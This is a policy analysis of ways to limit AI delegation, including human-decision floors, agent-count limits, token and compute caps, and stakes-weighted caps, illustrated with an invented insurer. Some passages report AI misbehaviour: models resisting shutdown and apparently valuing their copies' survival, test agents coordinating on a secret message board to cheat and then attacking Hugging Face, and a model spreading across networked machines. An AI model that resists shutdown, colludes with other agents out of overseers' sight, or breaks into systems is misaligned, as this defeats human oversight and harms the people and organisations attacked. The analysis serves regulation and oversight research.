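The cap triples the reviewers' caseload in their busiest month and lets their practice lapse in quiet months. The floor keeps caseload and practice steady, so it suits a rule meant to preserve skill. Park and colleagues state their minimum for human practice as a share of tasks, but someone who settles 500 claims a month presumably stays in practice whether the software settles 4,500 others or 45,000.

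A floor on the number of decisions people make does little to address the worry of Kulveit and colleagues. It would allow machines to make a thousand times more decisions than today as long as people made as many as they do now, and people would then have much less control over what happens to them. A floor also does little for workers who strike. When the reviewers stop work, the insurer falls below the floor, but the software still settles every claim unless the law requires it to stop too.

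A floor on human decisions is easier to audit than a share, because the auditor has to count only the human decisions, not the total. On a platform, the auditor wouldn't need to work out how many posts the software scanned and left up. The auditor would still need to check that a person really made each decision. X's statements are a warning, because a platform that acts on nearly everything the same day and reports almost no automation would easily pass a floor.

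### A share of the whole economy

A cap on AI's share of a whole economy would need a figure that national statistics do not contain. The nearest available figure is labour's share of income, the part of national income that workers receive as pay. It would probably fall if AI replaced many workers, but it can also fall when dominant firms raise their prices, and it includes the salaries of the engineers who build AI.

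A company's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Statisticians divide this into pay, profit and some taxes, but these figures don't show how the company did the work. Suppose a European payroll company sells services for €100 million, buys in €40 million and pays its staff €50 million. Ignoring taxes, its value added is €60 million and labour's share of it is 83%. The company then spends €2 million on an American AI service and cuts its pay bill by €20 million. Value added falls to €58 million and labour's share to 52%. If it had instead paid €2 million to an overseas contractor whose clerks did the same work by hand, these figures would be the same.

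AI's share of spending also depends on its price. If people do 100 tasks at €50 each and AI does 900 at €1 each, AI does 90% of the tasks but accounts for 15% of the spending. If the price of AI then falls to 10 cents a task, its share of spending drops below 2%, though it does as many tasks as before. A cap on that share would therefore loosen as AI became cheaper, which is when firms would use more of it.

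Economists get closer by breaking jobs into tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) measures how people use Claude by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. It then estimates the share of each occupation that Claude can perform, weighting tasks by how often Claude succeeds at them and how much they matter to the job. The estimate helps show which jobs are exposed, but it covers only one company's product and what that product could do. Calculating AI's share of output would also require data on every other AI vendor, how often firms actually hand over each task, and the value of the results.

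Task lists also describe work as people have organised it. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may never need to write a memo of key takeaways if they can communicate with each other in other ways. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues more broadly that the fraction of work done by AI is a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does.

### Who does the counting

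The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), numbered A.9581-B, would require reports on AI from any business operating in the state that employs more than fifty people or is publicly traded. By 1 March each year, the business would have to estimate how many employees it displaced, hired or moved to shorter or longer hours, and how many vacancies it left unfilled, "due in full or in part" to AI. It would also have to describe how often and for how long it uses AI and how people oversee it. The state's labour department would publish the totals by sector, region and size of business.

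Both chambers passed the bill in June 2026. It was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature on 22 July, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). In early September, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *New York A 9581*, still listed it as passed by the Senate, with no signature. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, considers a veto plausible because Hochul has vetoed other substantial AI bills under pressure from business.

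Even if she signs the bill, the reports would not show AI's share of decisions, work or output. They would give hours of AI use but no comparable figure for people, and an agent that runs all night may do less than one that runs for a minute. The phrase "in part" could cover nearly any redundancy at a firm that uses AI, or almost none, depending on who fills in the form. The bill sets a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to report and allows ninety days to correct the failure, but it does not provide for an audit of the estimates. According to Mondaq (2026), California's AI-Unemployment Tracker uses existing unemployment insurance claims instead of employers' estimates, but these are at best indirect evidence of what AI did.

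Whether a firm benefits from a high or low count depends on how the count is used. An AI company may want to report a large AI share while it is selling its models, but would prefer to report a small one under a cap. Banks have similarly had an interest in low figures when measuring their own risk for regulators.

Outside assessments are less useful when the assessors can't publish their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledging that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

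Anthropic also plans to embed independent evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams and says they will monitor metrics such as the index. They could test the 26% figure with fairly little effort by having people and another company's model rate a random sample of the same work records without seeing Claude's ratings.

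## Counting AI agents

A limit on agents per person avoids the denominator problem because nobody has to count what people do, but it requires a definition of a single agent.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, identifies an agent by its loop of planning a step, acting, observing the result and repeating. An auditor could therefore count loops, but an agent called an orchestrator can split up a task and give the parts to sub-agents, each with its own loop. The auditor could then count every loop, or count the orchestrator and its sub-agents as one system doing one job for one person.

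*How to Count AIs* opens with a story in which Claude starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and the copies work with models from several other companies. The user may be dealing with one agent, 18 Claudes or some larger combination. The paper proposes counting each set of beliefs and goals that work together to produce action as one agent, but concedes that such sets are very hard to find in a swarm.

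They also cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of the model itself. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that no other copy of them existed. These results suggest that some models act as if the survival of their copies matters to them, which would be a reason to count copies as one agent.

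Some philosophers consider still larger units. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a view on which all the running copies of a model that take on the same character make up one mind. One difficulty is that copies running at the same time can hold contradictory beliefs. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six candidates for an AI's self, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a single running instance, a collective and a character. Regulators need a unit that appears in records, so a running session or a named account is more useful to them than a character.

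### One orchestrator, four counts

Suppose the law allows ten agents per person, and an engineer at the invented insurer tells an orchestrator to check 50 claim files for fraud. Over the day the orchestrator starts 50 sub-agents, one per file. Each runs for half an hour, and no more than ten run at once.

| What the law counts | Agents | Effect of a limit of ten per person |
|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator together with its sub-agents | 1 | The engineer may run nine more orchestrators |
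| Sub-agents running at the busiest moment | 10 | She is exactly at the limit |
| Sub-agents started during the day | 50 | The insurer needs five people |
| All agents started, including the orchestrator | 51 | The insurer needs six people |

Under the first rule, the engineer could start 500 sub-agents a day and have 100 running at once. A rule that counted named accounts would be even looser, because all her orchestrators could share one account. If the law counted models, a company whose employees all used the same model would count as having one agent.

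The second rule doesn't count the orchestrator, which is also running. If it were counted, 11 agents would be running at the busiest moment and the engineer would have broken the law. Under the last rule, the insurer needs a sixth person because of the orchestrator, unless one sub-agent checks two files.

### Running at once, started, and agent-hours

The number of agents running at once matters to an overseer who must watch them live, while the number started matters more to one who reviews each agent's work afterwards. Agent-hours, the agents' combined running time, measure total activity. The average number running equals the number started per hour multiplied by the hours each one runs. If the engineer's day lasts eight hours, the average is 6.25 × 0.5, or about three sub-agents, although the peak is ten.

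The insurer can change these figures without changing the work. The next table leaves out the orchestrator and shows five ways to check the same 50 files.

| Arrangement | Most running at once | Started | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, one file each, up to ten at a time | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| Ten agents, five files each | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| One agent, all the files in turn | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| 50 agents, each ten times faster, one at a time | 1 | 50 | 2.5 |
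| One agent, ten times faster, all the files in turn | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

An agent that runs for longer does more work but still counts as one, whether a limit counts agents running or agents started. A limit on agent-hours accounts for running time but not for speed, because a faster agent uses fewer hours for the same work. If the agent in the last row ran for 25 hours, it would check 500 files and use no more agent-hours than the slow agent used to check 50. A limit on compute would work better here, since the fast agent still has to process about as much text for each file.

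### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents in the test were supposed to work independently on a very hard cybersecurity problem set. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, that roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and that roughly 700 joined the attack.

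The last two counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out over six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the 1,200 agents were in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and used the board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on the test. The attack grew out of that cheating.

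With a limit of ten agents per person, OpenAI would have needed 70 people for the attackers, 120 for the agents on the board, and at least 2,000 for the whole test. Only the last figure could have been known in advance, because nobody had planned the other two groups.

The incident also shows a problem with counting an orchestrator and its sub-agents as one agent. The test had no orchestrator at first, so each agent would have counted separately. According to Axios, the agent that created the board later handed its accumulated work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which assigned jobs across the swarm. An auditor might then have counted the whole swarm as one agent, and the official count would have fallen as the agents began to cooperate.

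### Davenport's figure of ten

Davenport cites this incident in his September 2026 call for a ban on large swarms. He cites no study or measurement for his figure of fewer than ten agents, and adds that even a group of people could not keep track of more.

His evidence is mostly a list of incidents, including attacks by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a site for sharing code, and intrusions into Australian government websites. These show that swarms can do harm, but he doesn't compare swarms with small groups of agents doing similar work. He also says the Hugging Face test involved 1,200 agents, but according to Axios that was only the number that found the message board.

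Davenport quotes a Google DeepMind paper that draws on Elinor Ostrom's research into shared resources and calls ease of monitoring the most critical factor in whether common governance is viable. That is a reason to keep swarms easy to monitor, but it doesn't support a limit of ten or any other number. He acknowledges that the researchers expect agents to monitor each other, though they regard how to do this as unsolved.

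The number of pairs of agents that could communicate is a better argument for Davenport's claim that even a group of people would fail. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,200 agents form 719,400. If 120 people each followed ten agents, together they would see both sides of only 5,400 pairs, less than 1% of the total. A company could therefore meet a limit on agents per person while most of the contact between agents crossed from one person's group to another's. This supports limiting the size of a connected swarm as well as the number of agents per person. How many agents one person can follow also depends on how often each agent needs attention, which Davenport's figure ignores.

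### What would enforce a limit

An enforcer would first have to tell agents apart from people and from each other. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* explains that agents now often act indistinguishably from their users. A website may therefore mistake ten agents for one busy customer. The paper recommends that an agent prove both its own identity and whose behalf it acts on. It also warns that a system that lets any software register for credentials without identifying itself creates many anonymous clients. A regulator who counted those registrations would not know how many agents or owners were behind them. Better credentials would tie each action to a person but would not limit how many agents that person runs.

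Registration could provide a count of AI agents if each copy had to register. The EU's database for high-risk AI doesn't register each copy. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes it as recording that a system exists and who provides it, so the entry would presumably be the same whether customers ran one copy or a million. *How to Count AIs* proposes registering a new kind of company that people own and AI systems run. Every official act would carry the company's digital certificate, which would identify the responsible owner. But one company could contain any number of agents, so counting companies would be a poor way to count agents.

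*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes something closer to a population limit. Each new copy of an agent would be entered in a register beneath the agent that created it. Software would check every attempt to create a copy against rules on how many copies an agent may make, how many generations of copies may follow and where the copies may run. Banks, airlines and others would refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

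The rules would also need a ceiling on the whole family of copies, because limits on each agent can still allow a large total. If every agent may create ten copies and the copies may go three generations deep, one agent can have 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 descendants without any agent breaking its own limit. The proposal includes ceilings on the whole family and also caps how often the family may refer decisions to a person. It allows further copying to be suspended when referrals exceed that rate, which protects the overseer's time even if the limit on copies is too high.

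The proposal has not yet been tested in simulation, and its designers accept that it can't stop someone from copying a freely downloadable model onto unregistered hardware. They cite an experiment by Anthropic in which such a model spread to all eight machines of a small network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made each machine trivial to break into. A register would miss copies outside the system until they tried to deal with a participating business.

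Some commercial software already limits how many agents can run at once. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding tool, gives default limits of 20 sub-agents at a time and three levels of nesting. The default of 20 is more than twice the number Davenport thinks a person can follow, and the user can change it. Some ways of starting a sub-agent, such as resuming an old one, can take the total above 20, and one mode ignores the limit. If the limit applies to each session, as it appears to, someone with five sessions open could run 100 sub-agents. This kind of limit could enforce a law only if the vendor locked it and counted sub-agents across all of a user's sessions.

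Counting agents across several vendors would require a shared way to tell which ones are running. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a common format for reporting each agent's state, with a history that operators can add to but not rewrite. The format includes states such as "under review", so the history could also show when a person intervened. An inspector could use the history to find when the most agents were running in a day, but would miss any agent that did not report.

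### What legislators have proposed

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes US bills on AI, none of which sets a maximum number of agents. The Frontier Act would require audits of AI developers based on their revenue and resources, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut advanced systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a ban on superintelligence. Schlosser's *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI 'swarms'* (2026) reports her warning about swarms, but her complaint is that Congress has lost three years on independent safety testing.

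The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to providing what a count of AI agents would need. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on 9 September 2026, citing the Hugging Face incident. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, for guidelines on finding, tracking and controlling agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). An organisation that followed them would have an inventory of its agents, which an inspector enforcing a cap would ask for first.

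Other proposals set numerical thresholds for things other than the number of agents. The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner, would apply to online platforms with at least 50 million US customers (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). It defines a user's agent as software that the user has expressly authorised to deal with a platform on their behalf, so an orchestrator and 50 sub-agents working under one authorisation might well count as one agent. Anthropic has been promoting a bill that would let the government block a model's release if it risked $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

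The Common Dreams opinion article *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* argues for limiting agents' powers, such as access to credentials, permission to run code and authority to spend money. Its main reason is that authority is easier to observe than intelligence, since a system either can or cannot reach a protected database. Authority is also easier to observe than the number of agents. At the insurer, 50 sub-agents that could only read claim files would face light rules however an inspector counted them, while a single agent that could release payments would face strict ones.

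## Using compute and tokens as the measure

Limiting what agents may do avoids the counting problem, but it doesn't limit how much they do. A limit on inference compute does.

Compute appeals to rule-makers because it leaves physical traces, and because the most capable models run in the data centres of a few companies, which meter the computation to bill for it. An inspector could use a firm's invoices to find out how much AI it used in a given month, but not how many decisions it delegated to AI.

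### Who holds the records

A model's vendor counts the input tokens the model reads and the output tokens it writes, and usually charges different prices for them. The vendor returns these counts with each reply, so the customer has them too. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens coding agents use by adding up these records for every call to a model. An auditor could do the same and compare the total with the vendor's.

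Spending is a weaker record of token use. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, warns that list prices leave out bulk discounts and business contracts, whose terms are mostly secret, so a regulator could not work out from a firm's bill how many tokens it used.

If a firm runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, the regulator can check only the firm's logs and electricity meter, because there are no vendor bills. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy for one output token at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, depending on model size. One kilowatt-hour could therefore correspond to anywhere from 500,000 to 10 million output tokens.

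The same range shows that the amount of compute per token varies. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, a language model does about two operations per token for each parameter, or weight, it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion operations per token, and a model a tenth of that size does about 20 billion.

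### From a one-line approval to a coding agent

A good measure of delegation should rise when people hand over more work and otherwise stay the same. To test how tokens relate to work, Bai and colleagues had agents built on eight models fix 500 real software faults, four times each. On average, a fix took 3,500 times as many tokens as a reasoning task that a model answers in one go, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about a coding problem. If a fix takes 3.5 million tokens, which is about the right order of magnitude, the reasoning task takes about 1,000 and the chat about 2,900. The approval and the long reasoning trace in this table are invented for comparison.

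| Work | Tokens | Equivalent in approvals |
|---|---|---|
| One-line approval of a 500-token form | 500 | 1 |
| Reasoning task answered in one go | 1,000 | 2 |
| Chat about a coding problem | 2,900 | 6 |
| Long reasoning trace | 20,000 | 40 |
| Coding agent fixing one fault | 3.5 million | 7,000 |

The task in the last row produces a single change to a program, which an engineer can accept or reject. Using the same number of tokens, software could approve 7,000 insurance claims without anyone reviewing them.

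Token counts also vary widely when the work is identical. Among an agent's four attempts at the same fault, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The extra tokens helped little, since success rates levelled off at moderate token use and the longer runs tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per fault than GPT-5. These models are about a year old, so the totals have probably changed, but *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) also finds large differences between runs of the same task.

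Token counts are also a weak guide to how hard a person would find the work. Software developers had estimated how long a professional would take to fix each fault. About 7% of the faults they put at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average fault they put at over an hour.

A firm can also lower its token count by changing its instructions. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) finds that more careful specifications substantially reduce token use for some coding tasks. Writing them is good practice, but the agent still does the whole task.

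### Tokens that read and tokens that decide

An agent's run uses so many tokens mainly because, as *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, every call to the model includes the conversation so far. If each call adds 1,000 tokens, the first call reads 1,000, the second reads 2,000, and n calls together read 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2. After 80 calls, the conversation is 80,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 3.24 million. Vendors can store the earlier part and charge less for reading it again, which lowers the bill but not the number of tokens processed.

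This gives firms a reason to split work among agents. Two agents that make 40 calls each would process 1.64 million tokens in total, provided neither needs to see what the other found. The firm would nearly halve its token count by doubling its number of agents, so a cap on tokens would encourage it to use more agents, while a cap on agents would discourage this.

Very few of the tokens that software processes are the decision itself. When it reads a 100,000-token claim file and answers "refuse", the decision is about one token long and the rest support it. If the law counted only output tokens, the refusal would use almost none of the cap. If it counted all tokens, the insurer could comply by having the software read less of the file before refusing, or by dropping the summary it writes to help a human reviewer check the decision.

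Machine checking also uses many tokens. *Tokenomics* (2026) studied 30 software projects run through ChatDev, a system in which AI agents divide up the stages of writing a program, and found that code review used 59% of the tokens on average. A firm that skipped review could finish about two and a half times as many projects on the same allowance. The result is preliminary and comes from one system, but it suggests that a tight token cap would push firms to cut checking first.

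### Deciding without tokens

A simple program can decide millions of cases with almost no compute. Suppose the invented insurer pays a $200 claim whenever the policy is active and the customer has made fewer than three claims that year. Looking up the policy and comparing the numbers might take 10,000 operations. Deciding all 90,000 small claims would then take 900 million operations, which a laptop can do in about a second, and would use no tokens. A language model that read a 500-token form for each claim would need about 10¹⁴ operations per claim, or ten billion times as many. With either method, the customer gets the same payment and no person makes the decision.

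An AI agent can write a program that decides insurance claims. If writing it took 3.5 million tokens, that would be about three tokens for each of the more than one million claims the program would decide in its first year. The insurer would use no more tokens however long the program ran. Credit scores, which the CJEU treated as decisions in the SCHUFA case, can take just as little compute, because many are weighted sums of a few dozen facts.

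Compute is a better guide for work that can't be reduced to rules, and AI research is the main example. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the supply of automated researchers as X = νZ, where Z is inference compute and ν is the research work done per unit of compute. A cap on Z therefore directly limits how much research machines can do, at least until ν grows.

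### How fast a fixed cap loosens

If the compute needed for the same work falls to a third each year, a fixed cap allows three times as much work after one year, nine times after two and 27 times after three. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a rate of about three from how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It uses only models that anyone can download and run, to separate the effect of better methods from that of fiercer competition, and then divides out the fall in hardware prices.

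Tadepalli pools that estimate with three others that measure efficiency in training, and gets a lower central figure with a wide range.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Gain per year | Work a fixed cap allows after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | Compute for the same work | 1.5× | 3.5× |
| Tadepalli, central | Compute for the same work | 2.5× | 16× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute for the same work | 3× | 27× |
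| Tadepalli, high end | Compute for the same work | 7.5× | 430× |
| Zhu | Price per token at equal quality | 1.7× | 4.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given score | 5–10× | 125–1,000× |

The first four rows apply to a cap in FLOP and the last two to a cap in dollars. Epoch AI found prices falling even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the score chosen, but doubted that the fastest falls would last. Zhu's data support that doubt. His index of quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year from January 2025, but did not fall between January and July 2026. He also could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, though he had token counts from only one date.

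Under a token cap, a firm can do more with each token by switching to a better model. Cheaper tokens don't loosen the cap, and switching to a smaller model doesn't save any tokens.

Estimates of efficiency gains differ partly because of model scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient over a decade, but finds that the gain could be only about 20 times for very small models. A firm that automates with small models might therefore see much less drift than a laboratory.

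The width of the range matters more than the central figure to a regulator setting a cap. Keeping a FLOP cap equally strict for three years would mean cutting it to between 1/3.5 and 1/430 of its starting value. A regulator who assumed the central figure could end up with a cap four times too low or 27 times too high.

Meanwhile, the price of running the most advanced models on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the models are larger and reason at greater length. A fixed cap therefore tightens over time for a laboratory that always wants the newest model and loosens for an insurer that wants the same claims settled. This is reasonable if the aim is to slow AI research, but it works poorly for keeping people involved in ordinary decisions.

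Tadepalli suggests capping efficiency gains. In his model, AI research can keep accelerating without more chips or staff only if efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. His central estimate is 1.07 doublings, so lowering that rate by about 6% would be enough to prevent the acceleration. The plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52, so the cut may be unnecessary or may have to be as large as 60%. The cap would also be hard to enforce, because an efficiency gain can be a few lines of code and leaves none of the physical traces that make compute an attractive measure.

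### Compute per overseer at the insurer

Suppose a law allows 100 million tokens a month for each overseer, and the insurer's software works on all 100,000 claims. The token figures per claim are invented, but they are higher for larger claims because those have longer files.

| Claim size | Claims a month | Tokens per claim | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 90,000 | 5,000 | 450 million |
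| $5,000 | 9,000 | 50,000 | 450 million |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |

The total is 1.9 billion tokens, or 95 million for each of the 20 reviewers, so the insurer complies. A reviewer who read 300 tokens a minute for all 150 hours would get through 2.7 million tokens, less than 3% of her share. The allowance therefore can't be justified by assuming that reviewers read everything the software reads.

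Suppose the regulator halves the allowance to 50 million tokens. The insurer could hire 18 more reviewers, which would raise review time from 1.8 to 3.4 minutes per claim, as the regulator presumably hoped. Instead, it could settle the small claims with a rule-based program and have the software read only 55% of each large file. Each change would save 450 million tokens, and together they would cost far less than 18 salaries. The same 20 people would then oversee the same number of claims, with worse information about the largest ones.

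The law must also specify when the overseers have to be present. Under a monthly allowance, the insurer could run its software overnight with no reviewer on duty. An hourly allowance of about 630,000 tokens for each reviewer on duty would prevent this and still cover the current workload.

If the law set the cap in FLOP instead, efficiency gains would gradually undo it. If efficiency tripled every year, the insurer could process 2.7 million claims a month after three years under the same cap, and each of its 20 reviewers would have four seconds per claim.

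The Decoder reports that Meta's more than 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is an average of about 700 million each, seven times the invented allowance, although much of it was probably agents re-reading their own histories.

### Caps on capability and caps on delegation

The best-known proposal to cap inference compute has a different purpose, which is to prevent AI that far exceeds human ability. It comes from Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, whose appendixes give example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. Whoever holds the chips would report the total computation to a government agency, and later to an international one. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

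The running limit caps the speed at which one system produces outputs at roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working together. At 200 billion operations per token, a system running at the limit could do the insurer's month of work in about four seconds. The cap therefore limits capability but puts almost no limit on delegation, since a firm could automate every decision it makes with systems far below the ceiling.

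Aguirre's accounting method is more relevant to delegation than his limits are. An auditor would add up every computation that could have changed an output, including training and the outputs of other models, back to the point where a person had made a "significant change" to the input. An orchestrator and the sub-agents whose results it used would therefore share one total, however the firm counted its agents. The total would measure how much work machines had done since a person last contributed something. Firms would have an incentive to have people make superficial edits to lower the total, so the auditor would have to judge which edits were significant.

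*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) comes closer to a limit on delegation by making an agent's compute depend on the consent of the people it affects. Verified people spend units of a special currency for or against letting the agent run. Each side's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which favours many small contributors over one large one. Five supporters who give 4 units each, 20 in all, count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 counts for only 36. If support exceeds opposition by a set minimum, the agent's chips receive a signed licence with a compute budget and an expiry date. The budget grows with the margin of support, up to a fixed safety ceiling.

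People in this scheme approve a period of operation, so they are more like voters than overseers who check particular decisions. Chandra and colleagues restrict the scheme to agents whose harm is reversible and grows with the compute they use. That excludes the insurer's rule-based program, which could refuse a million claims using almost no compute. The researchers leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it.

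### When staff inflate the count

Token use has already become a target at several companies. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked colleagues by tokens and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". The Decoder reports that some staff left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Fortune (2026) reports that the leaderboard came down two days after news of it broke, while a separate official dashboard for software engineers remained. Meta said the employee took the leaderboard down voluntarily.

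Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token consumption on internal leaderboards. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily*, citing the Financial Times, reports that staff used an in-house agent platform to raise their scores and that Microsoft employees behaved similarly. These accounts come largely from employees speaking to reporters, and none shows what fraction of the tokens was used unnecessarily.

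These employees had a reason to use more tokens, whereas a cap would give firms a reason to use fewer, or to move work to unmetered machines. But if a regulator based each firm's allowance on its past use, as some emissions schemes have done with pollution permits, firms would gain by running agents on pointless tasks before the cap took effect. Under that rule, Meta's 60 trillion tokens, including the padding, would have given it a very large allowance.

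## Weighting decisions by what is at stake

A count of agents, tokens or decisions doesn't reflect how much depends on each one. A stakes weight is a multiplier that makes a consequential decision count for more than a trivial one. The cap then limits AI's share of the weighted total.

The invented insurer handles 100,000 claims a month, worth $163 million. A 50% cap on AI's share of decisions would let software settle all 1,000 of the $100,000 claims and 49,000 of the $200 ones, which together make up 67% of the money. If software settled only the 90,000 claims of $200, it would control 11% of the money, but the insurer would break the cap because software would make 90% of the decisions. If software also settled the 9,000 claims of $5,000, it would make 99% of the decisions and control 39% of the money.

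If claims are weighted by the amount claimed, the same 50% cap permits both of the last two arrangements. Software could also settle 185 of the largest claims, leaving people to settle 815 of the 100,000.

### The same practice under four weights

The simplest way to weight decisions is by money, which an auditor can check against the insurer's files. The weight has to be the amount claimed, not the amount paid, which is zero for every refused claim.

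Claims can be weighted by expected loss, which is the chance that software gets a claim wrong multiplied by the cost of the mistake. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1% of small claims, 3% of middle-sized ones and 10% of large ones, and each mistake costs $200, $5,000 and $100,000 respectively. The weights are then $2, $150 and $10,000 per claim.

Reversibility is how easily someone can undo a mistake. The insurer can correct a $200 error with a second payment, but a family that has sold its damaged house cannot easily get it back. Suppose a regulator assigns 1, 10 and 100 points to the three sizes of claim.

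Decisions could be weighted by their effect on a person's rights by counting only refusals, since those deny customers something they believe the policy promises. Suppose the insurer refuses 5% of small claims, 10% of middle ones and 20% of large ones.

| Weight | AI's share if it settles small claims | AI's share if it settles small and middle claims | What a 50% cap permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw count) | 90% | 99% | Neither |
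| Money | 11% | 39% | Both |
| Expected loss | 2% | 13% | Both |
| Reversibility | 32% | 64% | Small claims only |
| Rights | 80% | 96% | Neither |

The choice of weight therefore matters at least as much as the choice of a 50% limit. Small changes in how a weight is scored can matter too. If the regulator gave small claims 2.2 points for reversibility instead of 1, their weighted share would rise from 32% to 51%, and automating them would become illegal.

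Expected loss also falls as software improves. If software made half as many mistakes, its claims would weigh half as much and the insurer could automate more. That is reasonable if the cap is meant to catch errors, but it would undermine a cap meant to keep people involved. The rights weight has a different loophole. If software approved claims and passed every likely refusal to a person, AI's share would be 0%, although people would see only 5,600 claims a month.

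### Tiers in Canada and the EU

Governments have mostly sorted automated decisions into tiers instead of giving each one a multiplier. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to most federal institutions, has four levels. In the April 2023 version, they work as follows.

| Level | Impact | How long it lasts | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
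| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None required |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | None required |
| III | High | Hard to reverse, ongoing | People can intervene at set points, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible, perpetual | Same as Level III |

In effect, the directive lets AI make all final decisions at the lower two levels and none at the upper two. A department cannot offset an automated Level III decision with thousands of easy ones, as it could under a weighted cap. But the directive requires no more human involvement when a department makes nine million Level II decisions than when it makes nine.

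The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft, GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive*, kept the line between Levels II and III. It also proposed that, at the lower levels, people take part in quality assurance and be able to override the software.

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by use. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and classes some systems as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Chatbots and some other systems must meet transparency rules, and most remaining software faces few rules or none. The Act will require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them, which is weaker than Canada's rule that a person must decide. For remote biometric identification, such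 as matching faces in a crowd, the Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not settling water damage claims. The hypothetical insurer could therefore automate a $100,000 house claim without its system being classed as high-risk.

### One wrong rule, 90,000 times

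Weighting decisions one by one can miss errors that many of them share. If a faulty rule underpays each of the 90,000 small claims by $50, customers lose $4.5 million in a month, as much as if the insurer had wrongly refused 45 of its largest claims. Few people will dispute a $50 shortfall, so the error could go uncorrected for a long time.

Weighting claims by expected loss does not capture the risk that many fail at once. Suppose each of 90,000 small claims a month independently has a 1% chance of a $50 underpayment. Customers lose about $45,000 a month, give or take $1,500. If there is instead a 1% chance each month that a bad update underpays every claim by $50, the average loss is still $45,000 a month, but most months have no loss and an occasional month has a loss of $4.5 million. The standard deviation is 300 times larger (the square root of 90,000), but each claim's weight is 50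 cents in both cases.

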